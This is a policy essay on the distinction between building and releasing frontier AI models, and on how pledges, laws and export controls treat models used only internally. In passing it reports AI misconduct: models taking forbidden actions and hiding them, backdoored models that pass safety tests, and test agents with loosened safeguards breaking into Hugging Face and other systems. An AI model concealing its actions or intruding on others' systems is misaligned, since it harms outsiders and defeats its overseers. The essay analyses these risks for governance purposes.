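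This scenario requires several failures at once. The AI has to carry its unwanted goals from one task to the next, conceal them from people and other AI systems, and gain access to resources that the company could have withheld. No known system has done all of this. But Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its models had on rare occasions taken clearly forbidden actions, and even more rarely had seemed to deliberately obscure having done so. Mythos Preview was Anthropic's best-aligned model to date by nearly every measure the company had, yet Anthropic judged the overall risk from misaligned behaviour to be higher than with previous models, though still very low. A more capable system can do more damage when it misbehaves, so the overall risk can rise even if it misbehaves less often.

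In the second scenario the AI obeys, and the danger comes from the people who control it. Suppose an executive and a few trusted researchers have sole access to a much stronger system. They could use it for hacking, propaganda and planning that once needed many accomplices, any of whom might have refused or talked. In the extreme case, they could seize power from a government. Stix and her co-authors worry that nobody outside would notice the system's progress, because software can improve without new data centres.

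A company would need a large lead to gain unchecked power, and such a lead is hard to get while research needs scarce chips and rivals are usually only months behind. Close competition therefore makes this outcome harder to reach, but it also gives developers a reason to neglect precautions.

An unreleased model can also be stolen. Acharya and Delaney describe five security levels that the research organisation RAND proposed for AI developers in 2024. The lowest is enough against amateur hackers, and the highest should withstand the world's most capable attackers. In its documentation for Gemini 2.5, Google claimed alignment with the second level. If a hostile state stole an internal model's weights, it would get the model without the filters applied to customers, and holding back the release would no longer prevent misuse.

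An intruder could also tamper with a model and leave it in place. In 2024 researchers showed that a model could pass safety tests and still misbehave when given a particular trigger. If a company used such a model to help train the next one, the fault might carry over. Acharya and Delaney doubt that competition will make companies spend enough on security, since it is expensive, slows down work and takes years to build properly. A developer in a hurry to build has reason to put security off.

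The clearest evidence that an unreleased model can harm outsiders comes from a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent was responsible but not which model it ran on. OpenAI then admitted that the agents had run on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model it had not yet released, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test.

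OpenAI said in a later technical report that, besides Hugging Face, its agents had got into systems belonging to a customer of Modal Labs and into a user's account at a third service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. Because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, the incident does not show how much the stronger model contributed. But no customer caused the incident, and a later launch date would not have prevented it.

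### Risks after release

Once a model is on sale, strangers can use it to break into computers or get help making a weapon. A developer that sells access can watch for such use, block requests and close accounts. It gives up this control if it publishes the weights, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*.

A release also helps rivals catch up, which makes AI less safe if their safeguards are weaker than the leader's. It may bring the next dangerous capability sooner, which is why Anthropic initially held back its first Claude.

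A race to release puts particular pressure on testing. The mistake in Bard's first advertisement was merely embarrassing, but a similar oversight in the filters on a model that can hack would be far more serious. Anthropic admitted that, late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it had found oversights that put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities and relying too much on its monitoring of the model's written reasoning. Anthropic's staff were already using the model, so the company had not avoided the risks of internal use. If it had also been rushing to sell the model, the public might have had it before Anthropic found the problems.

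Delaying release also has drawbacks. Customers try things that a company's testers do not, and outside researchers can examine a released model and publish what they find. The prospect of angry customers also gives a company a reason to fix faults that its own engineers might tolerate. A developer that spends an extra six months using a model internally without testing it further gets none of these benefits.

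### Time to prepare

A gap between building and release is mainly useful because it gives defenders time to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's appearance in the best models and its spread to everyone an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments could help power and water companies improve their security against hacking and plan how to recover from large attacks. Governments could also prepare for biological weapons by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and investing in vaccines that work against many viruses.

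Toner proposes this as an alternative to keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands indefinitely, which she thinks would fail. The best models keep getting more expensive to train, so a government can track the few companies that could build them. But any given ability quickly gets cheaper to reproduce. She thinks an ability that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. Restrictions would have to cover more and more people, becoming more invasive and less effective.

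Pilz and colleagues attribute the fall in training cost to better chips and better algorithms. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy in AI chips doubled about every two years. Better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Together, these rates make a given ability about 3.6 times cheaper to train each year. At that pace, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $28 million after one year, $8 million after two and $2 million after three. The image recognition figures may not hold for language models, but the cost of training a language model to a given ability is also falling.

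Every developer can train a better model each year on the same budget, so the companies with the largest budgets usually reach a new capability first while smaller ones catch up with an old one. Pilz and his co-authors conclude that dangerous abilities will probably appear first at a few large developers. Those developers could use their stronger models to find weaknesses before attackers do. This works less well where attacking is much easier than defending, which may be true of biology.

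Anthropic tried this approach when it restricted access to Mythos Preview. It warned, in the passage Willison quoted, that such abilities would soon spread, potentially to people not committed to using them safely. According to Fortune (2026), its partners included Apple, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Anthropic's competitor Google, along with about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June the initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations.

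That is a lot of work for eight weeks, although the number comes from Anthropic and counts flaws found, not flaws fixed. Defenders benefit only once someone has written a fix and users have installed it. Organisations outside the programme could benefit from fixes to shared software but could not scan their own software. Anthropic later let security teams apply for three tiers of access, which partly solved this problem.

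The time that defenders can actually use is

usable time = date attackers get the capability − date defenders learn of it.

No single developer controls when attackers get the capability, because another developer may make it widely available first or someone may steal it. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Filters on the public version of GPT-5.5 made it harder to misuse, so defenders kept some of their advantage. An open-weight model would be worse for defenders because attackers can remove its filters. Epoch AI estimates that open models lag by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Counting from the release of GPT-5.5, an open equivalent would arrive in late October or November 2026. Defenders would then have had between six and eight months.

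A developer can more easily change the date on which defenders learn of a capability. A longer release lag helps defenders only if somebody tells them what is coming. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. Acharya and Delaney support using the internal period as a buffer, but they describe policymakers in 2025 as "flying blind" about what companies had built. Hugging Face had to deal with the break-in before OpenAI told it which models were responsible.

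Announcing a capability also creates risks. Rivals learn what is possible, thieves learn what is worth stealing, and in a decisive race competitors could respond by cutting safety. Stix and colleagues recommend giving selected staff and government agencies details of a system's abilities and safeguards before the company uses it internally. This would let officials prepare without informing every competitor. Confidential disclosure is a good first step, but officials can't fix a hospital's software in secret, so they would need to warn the people who run it soon afterwards.

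Toner sets two limits on her argument. If AI progresses very fast, several new threats could arrive at once and the buffers could be too short to matter. Her approach also does not address the loss of control over AI systems, because society has long experience of adapting to new weapons but has never dealt with machines more capable than people. Release dates matter less for that danger, since it begins when a company first runs the system. The longer the company keeps the system secret, the longer outsiders are exposed to the danger without knowing.

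### Four positions in the race

A developer can cause an accident with its own model even if it was not first to build, and can make misuse easier by publishing weights even if it was not first to release. Being first has the most effect on how much warning everyone else gets. The examples in the table are the closest available, since outsiders rarely know who built first. Those early models were too weak to pose most of the dangers listed, but a much stronger model in the same position would pose them.

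| Position | Closest example | Main dangers | Time for defenders to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to build, first to release | OpenAI with o1, probably | Hurried testing, and misuse of an ability that nobody has faced before | As long as the developer waits, if it warns them |
| First to build, not first to release | Google with LaMDA | Accidents, theft and hidden power inside the company | Ends when a rival releases, however cautious the builder is |
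| Not first to build, first to release | OpenAI with ChatGPT | Hurried testing, and the loss of whatever protection the first builder's delay gave | May be very short if the first builder kept quiet |
| Not first to build, not first to release | DeepSeek with R1 | Neglect of safety in order to catch up, and irreversible spread if the developer publishes weights | Longer, because an earlier release has already revealed the ability |

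## Which kind of first do company pledges and laws refer to?

A pledge or a law starts to apply when a certain event happens, which lawyers call its trigger. For an AI model, the trigger might be training it, letting staff use it, giving partners access or releasing it to the public. These events can be far apart. Staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, partners got access on 7 April, and its successor, Fable 5, was released to the public on 9 June. A duty triggered by staff use would have started six weeks before one triggered by partner access, and fifteen weeks before one triggered by the successor's public release.

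### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind the frontier?

Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety* (2023) six days before it let businesses apply to use its first chatbot. The company wrote that it generally did not publish its research on making AI more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said that it intended to be careful about demonstrating frontier abilities and that it had delayed deploying the first Claude.

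All of this concerns what the company releases. In the same essay, Anthropic argued for building frontier models, because some dangers might appear only in systems close to human level and some safety methods work only on large models. It thought that a safety company far behind the frontier could not do the most important research. Anthropic had not yet committed to a limit on building, but it intended to commit to not developing models beyond a certain level unless it could meet safety standards. Six months later, it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

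Even as a pledge about releases, the sentence would be hard to enforce, because it refers to the rate of progress rather than the level of capability. A company could release the best model on the market without speeding up the field if its rivals were about to release equally good ones. It could also speed up the field with a second-best model that showed rivals a new method. Comparing test scores at launch would not reveal whether a release had sped up the field.

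The dispute began in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that it "sets new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks". A critic commenting on the forum post *Anthropic AI made the right call* contrasted this with what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had apparently told Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, an investor, in private. Moskovitz came away believing in a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". A post about a later model, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, adds that the pseudonymous writer Gwern had the same impression, and describes this as Anthropic's general attitude around 2022, "although not a hard public commitment".

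If the promise was about releases, Anthropic could train models as good as anyone's, or better, as long as the models it sold were no better than those its competitors sold. The word "launch" supports this reading, as does the company's decision to hold back the first Claude until the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. If the promise was about building, Anthropic should not have trained a model beyond the frontier even for its own research. The evidence for this reading is thinner, mainly early remarks from inside the company that it should not try to build much bigger models than its competitors. At least one employee remembered no promise of either kind, only an intention to think carefully about when to release.

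Claude 3's defenders argued that it was only slightly better than GPT-4 on most tests, which might not count as a meaningful advance. GPT-4 had also been on sale for almost a year, and OpenAI may well have had a stronger model in-house. If so, Claude 3 advanced the frontier of what the public could use but not of what had been built, and releasing it could have broken only a promise about releases. Mythos Preview, by contrast, was available only to Anthropic's staff for six weeks. During that time, building it could have broken a promise about building but not one about releases, however far ahead it was.

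Critics also pointed to a pitch in which Anthropic reportedly told investors that leading companies might soon get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. The pitch is compatible with a promise about releases, because a company can build a large private lead without ever releasing the best product. But Anthropic seems unlikely to have raised billions of dollars on a plan to always sell inferior models. Most likely, Amodei described an intention about releases, and some of his listeners took it for a commitment.

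### Promises that depend on rivals

Early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Anthropic needed to know only about its own models to keep this commitment. Version 3.0 replaced the commitment on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. Williams and Freund call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

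Anthropic's reason was that pausing alone might make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who takes significant responsibility for the change, points out that Anthropic had always warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. But it concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

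Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. Under the most important one, Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a "significant lead". The conditions about competitors and the lead both refer to building models, so a rival's product launch matters only as evidence of what the rival can build.

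A model counts as "highly capable" only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year and the computing power used triples, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, the gain would be 81-fold. Anthropic is not known to have declared that any of its models meets this standard, so the clause has probably not yet obliged it to delay anything.

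If a model did meet the standard, Anthropic could hardly apply the clause without knowing what its rivals had built in private. It admits that it will often know too little to tell whether a clause of this kind applies. Suppose a rival today releases a model as good as one that Anthropic's staff had six months ago. Anthropic appears to be six months ahead, but if the rival held its model for four months before release, the real lead is two months. In general,

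capability lead = apparent lead − rival's release lag,

where the apparent lead runs from Anthropic's capability date to the rival's release date. Anthropic knows its own dates, which outsiders often do not, but it still has to guess the rival's lag. "Significant" also has no definition in months.

The clause requires Anthropic to delay only if it has clear evidence that it leads, but lets it stop delaying once it no longer believes it does. A rumour about a rival, like the one that started OpenAI's work on the Millennium problems, might be enough to end the delay. Hidden models therefore make a delay less likely to begin and likely to end sooner. Anthropic could reply that no company would promise to keep waiting while a rival with hidden models overtakes it. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover.

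The appendix has two other commitments. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong case for its safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions and delay until it has done so. A single secretive developer, such as Safe Superintelligence, could make such evidence impossible to get. Anthropic will also make a significant effort to match a competitor's clearly better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost. This second commitment is much easier to apply, because the competitor may publish a description of the safeguard, but it does not necessarily require a delay.

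None of these clauses requires Anthropic to wait if a careless rival is close behind. But if Anthropic thinks the industry is creating a high level of risk, and it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks from other developers' models, its risk report must compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of competitors. If this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

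Anthropic's reporting duties depend only on its own models. Risk reports cover all publicly deployed models and any internal model that Anthropic decides could pose significant new risks, including at least those it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Under version 3.1, Anthropic had to publish a discussion of such an internal model within 30 days of that decision, rather than within 30 days of its staff first using the model. Version 3.3 changed the approach to these updates, according to Anthropic's online version history (2026). The history lists no change to the competitor commitments in versions 3.2 or 3.3, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, still has an appendix for them.

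OpenAI's similar clause refers to release. When OpenAI announced a revised Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had really changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. OpenAI could apply this wording without knowing about unreleased models, because it can test a rival's product much as any customer can. It also could not use a rumour about a rival's private model as an excuse to weaken its safeguards. But OpenAI might still misjudge whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, because the rival's filters are easier to test than its security against theft.

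### When do the laws begin to apply?

Kwon and Casper examined how the main AI laws, as of January 2026, treat internal use. The European Union's AI Act covers a system once a company places it on the market or puts it into service, and putting it into service includes supplying it for the company's "own use". The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, and these mention only placing a model on the market. But under a passage in the Act's preamble, a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service.

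Staff usually connect a model to code, tools and databases, which makes it part of a system. Kwon and Casper therefore think that the Act covers most models in regular internal use, although the Act's boundaries remain untested. The Act exempts research and testing done before a system goes into service, as well as systems that exist solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think a model that speeds up commercial AI development does not qualify for the scientific exemption.

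The EU's Code of Practice explains how developers can comply with the rules for general-purpose models. Companies that sign it agree to assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life, and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. But they only have to file a detailed report on a model when they place it on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. This is hard to reconcile with the preamble, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the detailed report should be due then too.

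California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have nearly identical provisions on internal use. Both define deploying a model as making it available to a third party, and require a developer to publish a report before deploying a new frontier model. Partners are third parties, so by this definition Anthropic deployed Mythos Preview on 7 April, even though the public could not use it. The deployment that triggers the report falls between the capability date and the release date.

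Both laws also cover the period before deployment. Large developers must explain how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight. They must review their assessments when they decide to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to how many people use a model, for how long, or how much they rely on it. After a 24-hour review, Anthropic let its staff use Mythos Preview widely, which sounds extensive, but a company could argue that a few weeks of trials are still development.

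Large developers must also send officials confidential summaries of these risks every quarter. If a model enters use in late February, officials might not read about it until a summary arrives after the end of March. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so that summary might have given officials only a few days' notice. Officials would not receive the underlying test data, and neither law gives them an independent way to check the company's account.

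Another difficulty is that internal models keep changing. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January, then trains further every day in February while connecting it to more tools. By March it may be much more capable, even though no single change was large enough to require disclosure under the company's own criteria. Quarterly reports at least limit how long such changes can go unreported.

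The two state laws differ in other ways. New York requires large developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew every two years. California has no register, but it protects some employees who report dangers. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and California gives them 15 days, but both allow only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York finalised its act after Kwon and Casper wrote, so some details may have changed. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

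The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would cover building advanced AI as well as releasing it, but it would be hard to enforce against a developer that releases nothing. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, even for unreleased systems, but officials would need to know which developers to ask. The penalty for refusing is a ban on deployment, which the bill defines as giving access to someone outside the company. That ban would have little effect on a developer that kept its system in-house.

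### The 30 days in Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates based on classified tests of their hacking ability. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government early access to these models. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

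News reports and the order differ on when the government would get access. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) put it at 30 days before developers plan to release a model to the public. But the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for access for up to 30 days before developers plan to release a model "to other trusted partners".

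Under the order's wording, the government would see a model before the developer's partners do, and could help choose those partners. For Mythos Preview, a window opening thirty days before partners got the model would have begun on 8 March, when Anthropic's staff had been using it for twelve days. A window opening thirty days before the public got Fable 5 would have begun on 10 May, when partners had already had Mythos Preview for more than a month. The wording leaves open when the window would begin for a developer that skips partners and releases straight to the public.

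The White House originally proposed a 90-day window, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft. The White House postponed a signing ceremony in May over concerns that the order could make American companies less competitive. For Mythos Preview, a 90-day window before partner access would have opened on 7 January, almost seven weeks before Anthropic's staff began using the model, so Anthropic would have had to delay its partners' access to offer the full 90 days.

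No window would open for a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which staff used heavily but the company had no plans to release. The order does let developers ask whether a model "under development" counts as a covered frontier model. The America First Policy Institute notes that it is unclear whether, or at what stage, this would involve government testing during development. Even if it did, a developer that wanted to keep its model secret would not have to ask.

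### Export controls on two named models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government imposed a compulsory rule that banned Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which led the company to withdraw both models from everyone. Someone had shown that users could get around the models' safeguards, and officials worried that foreign military intelligence services might use the models. According to a reportedly leaked version of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, the ban covered anyone outside the United States and all foreign citizens inside it, including those who worked for Anthropic.

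On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to provide the models to specific trusted partners and their foreign employees. Four days later it lifted the controls on Fable 5, citing further progress on safeguards.

These controls restricted foreign employees, so they applied to use inside the company, unlike the executive order's 30-day window. But the leaked letter named only "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", not successors or equally capable models. If a successor to Mythos finished training in late June and faced no controls, as some reports suggest, foreign employees could have used the stronger model while the government still barred them from the weaker one.

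Naming specific models makes little sense as a way to keep hacking ability out of foreign hands, but it was practical. Everyone knew which products the letter covered, and officials were responding to a demonstration on Anthropic's existing models. A ban on anything as capable as Mythos 5 would have required a way to measure capability, and the classified tests in the executive order were not due until 1 August.

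The table compares these pledges and rules by their triggers.

| Pledge or rule | What triggers it | Does it apply to a model that only staff use? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 essay | Publishing capabilities research or demonstrating frontier abilities | No |
| Promise that Moskovitz understood | Launching a model that meaningfully advances the frontier | No |
| Anthropic's "significant lead" clause | Having a highly capable model, or being about to, with clear evidence that no rival soon will | Yes |
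| OpenAI's competitor clause, as announced in 2025 | A rival's release of a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Not if the model is the rival's |
| EU AI Act | Placing a model on the market or putting a system into service, including for own use | Probably |
| EU Code of Practice | The model's whole life for risk assessment, but placing it on the market for a detailed report | Partly |
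| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Third-party access for public reports, and internal use for risk reviews and confidential summaries | Partly |
| Executive Order 14409 | A plan to give trusted partners access | Only if the developer asks for a designation |
| June 2026 export controls | Foreigners' access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5 | Only if it is one of those two |

### Telling the government sooner

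The America First Policy Institute argues that a model begins to affect national security when a company trains it, and proposes three ways for the government to learn about unreleased models. The simplest is for officials to interpret the executive order's words about models under development as including access to them, which would remain voluntary. A stricter option is for the president to require leading companies to submit such models to agencies such as the NSA and the Treasury. The third is for companies to report regularly, perhaps monthly, on the abilities of their best undisclosed models. These reports might also cover how much computing power the models use and any weaknesses in their security. The president could make reporting compulsory or leave it voluntary.

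Disclosure would begin as soon as any model matched or beat the company's own best on the classified tests, whatever its stage of development. The institute chose this rule so that a company could not avoid disclosure by altering a model slightly or claiming that it did not intend to release that version. But the rule could apply very often, because each saved copy of a model may beat the last towards the end of training. A company would have to keep testing these copies to know when it had something to disclose. Exempting small improvements would reduce the work, but several exempt improvements could add up to a large one.

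Companies also have legitimate secrets to protect. Kwon and Casper include among these how companies build and test their models, and note that information could leak to competitors through a security breach or become public under transparency laws. The executive order promises confidentiality and protection against theft by insiders, but each agency given access is another place secrets could leak from. A monthly list of security weaknesses would be especially useful to a thief. A short confidential notice that a model exists, with its test scores, would reveal much less, but officials could not use it to check the company's claims or find flaws in their own software.

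Extending the June export controls to every new internal model would burden companies more. The institute estimates that more than half of the researchers at leading AI companies are foreign nationals, so such a rule could stop much of a company's staff from working on its newest models. The institute's three proposals would give the government access or information without taking the model away from employees.

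Regulators in other dangerous industries already handle valuable secrets. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit their trial plans before they test a drug on people. AI regulators would need secure facilities and staff who understand the technology, which would take time and money. But the nuclear and drug precedents suggest that trade secrets alone are not a good reason to delay oversight until release.

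Kwon and Casper describe triggers that would not require a regulator to decide when development ends. One is how the company uses a model, such as whether it relies on the model for important work, gives it access to sensitive systems or runs it with reduced safeguards. This fits the risks of internal use well, but regulators would have to rely on the company to report its use honestly. Another is the total computing power used to run the model. Regulators could check this more easily, but a company might use a lot of computing power on something harmless or very little on something dangerous.

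Any of these rules would need penalties, and officials would need a way to discover violations. Employees may be the only people who know that a company has hidden a model, which is a good reason to protect those who report it. As one penalty, Kwon and Casper suggest restricting a company's releases until it shows that its internal use complies with the rules. That would put pressure on OpenAI or Anthropic, which need customers, but very little on a company with no product to sell.

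## How do people use the two notions when they argue about the race?

A pledge or a law usually names the event that triggers it, but people who argue in public about the AI race rarely explain what would count as winning. After Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as the newsletter writer Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A country could win by building the best models, by selling them or by making the most use of them, and evidence that it leads in one may prove little about the others.

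### The American lead over China

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two scenarios for the AI contest between the United States and China. In one, the US tightens its export controls on chips, stops Chinese developers from distilling American models, and has a commanding lead by 2028. Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible. In the other, the US does not act and China catches up or pulls ahead. Anthropic writes that whether the arrival of very powerful AI goes well "depends in part on where the most capable systems are built first".

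Anthropic makes an argument about when a capability is first built. If a Chinese laboratory had developed a model as strong as Claude Mythos Preview before any American laboratory did, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to a system that finds and combines software flaws by itself. It could have used that system to attack American infrastructure without anyone releasing the model. Anthropic expects that a government could put a new military capability of this kind into use within weeks.

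Some of Anthropic's evidence does bear on building, if indirectly. It cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and chips limit what a country can train. Anthropic also cites estimates that American systems are at least several months ahead. Outsiders usually base such estimates on released models, so the estimates can overstate or understate the lead. Anthropic adds that Chinese developers seem to be moving towards keeping their best models proprietary. If they also keep some of them unreleased, release dates will be an even less reliable guide to what China has built.

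A government does not automatically have access to the models built in its country. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, complain that American national security agencies do not get the latest models early, whereas China requires its civilian and military sectors to work together. If they are right, the Chinese government would be able to use a Chinese capability lead sooner than the American government can use an American one. That makes Anthropic's hypothetical case more worrying, but also makes the existing American lead less useful to Washington.

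Other analysts think the contest to build first is the wrong one to watch. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) contrasts a sprint to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI as capable as people across most intellectual work, with a marathon to spread AI through the economy, and argues that the US is training for the sprint. *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), similarly argues that the US will not win simply because OpenAI's models beat Chinese ones on benchmarks, since the largest long-term benefits will go to countries that turn inventions into widely used technology.

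Adoption is a third measure, separate from being first to build or first to release. Someone has to release a model before many people can use it, but that company can be in another country. Chinese factories and American start-ups can run open-weight models from each other's countries. Adoption also has no single date, because it depends on how many people use AI and how much they benefit from it.

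A country could trail in both building and releasing AI models and still gain more from them. Suppose country A's models make a worker 30% more productive, and 10% of its workers use them. Country B's older models add only 20%, but 40% of its workers use them.

| Country | Gain per user | Share of workers using AI | Gain across all workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| B | 20% | 40% | 8% |

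The sum works for economic output, where many small gains add up, but not for hacking, where one team with one very good model may be enough. So the two camps are partly arguing about different things. Anthropic's case is convincing for abilities that a state can use immediately and in secret, and the adoption case is convincing for growth. RAND and CNAS both published in 2025, before any developer had announced a model that could hack as well as Mythos Preview.

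Evidence about adoption is also easy to misread. Kahl and Mitre write that China leads the world in installing industrial robots and is pioneering factories that run without human workers. This is evidence of automation, but many industrial robots do not need a frontier language model. Anthropic replies, in effect, that businesses have been slower to adopt Chinese open-weight models than closed frontier ones. That measures whose models businesses choose rather than how much Chinese businesses use AI. Kahl and Mitre also quote David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, as saying that America wins if 80% of the world uses its technology. A country could pass that test by exporting chips and cloud services without having the best model.

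The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Kahl and Mitre count building the best models as one of five races, and want the US to protect its lead there. Anthropic ranks model capability as the most important of four fronts, but two of the others are adoption at home and distribution abroad. It accepts that China could make up for somewhat weaker models by adopting them faster and more widely.

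### What would a pause stop?

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed the unreleased Model 2 while OpenAI was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra. An AI analyst who goes by ChrisGPT told Axios that it would be notable if one of the leaders were the only one not pacing itself. The analyst said Anthropic's "not committing to a pause internally" would "most likely propel them to reach AGI first".

Reaching AGI first depends on when each developer builds it. The prediction therefore needs evidence that Anthropic's rivals had slowed their building. A delay to Astra's release is not such evidence, because a developer can postpone a launch and keep training at full speed.

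OpenAI had also restricted some internal work, but with little effect. It paused reinforcement learning, a training stage based on trial and reward, on its newest deployment models for two weeks, and on 7 August it moved Astra into more secure computing environments. Over the next week, according to The Next Web, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in question, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Three weeks after the restrictions, OpenAI began training the stronger model that later solved the Navier–Stokes problem. ChrisGPT was right that a company gains on rivals that pause internally, but OpenAI's internal work had largely continued.

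OpenAI treats building and releasing AI systems as separate choices. In a September post that Fortune (2026) quoted, it said people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". A pause might stop a company from training stronger models, using the ones it has, or selling them. Two well-known essays from that month are mainly about training.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Alignment means getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards. He said OpenAI would hold back further scaling as needed, and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. He wanted OpenAI to deploy powerful models to protect computer systems against other AI, and did not ask for fewer releases. He called this need for defence the strongest argument for continuing to train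 much smarter models quickly. His essay appeared on 6 September, a day after the internal model produced the Navier–Stokes result and two days before the public heard of it.

Six days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because agents at OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face during a test. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. Neither danger begins with a release, so his reasons fit a slowdown in building. But he also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and the only step Anthropic committed to alone was to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. Such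 evaluators can check whether a company keeps a promise to slow down, but their presence does not slow it.

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call, then added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This would lengthen the delay between building and release without changing when capabilities are developed, which is a very different policy from Amodei's. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* avoids the confusion by defining pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction *develop* AIs above a specified level, a definition that excludes Musk's version.

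In November Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a limit, measured by perplexity, that none of them will cross until they can monitor AI better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes perplexity as a measure of how well a model predicts the next token in text held back from its training, with lower values meaning better predictions. On OpenAI's main test set, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce striking mathematical results. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be.

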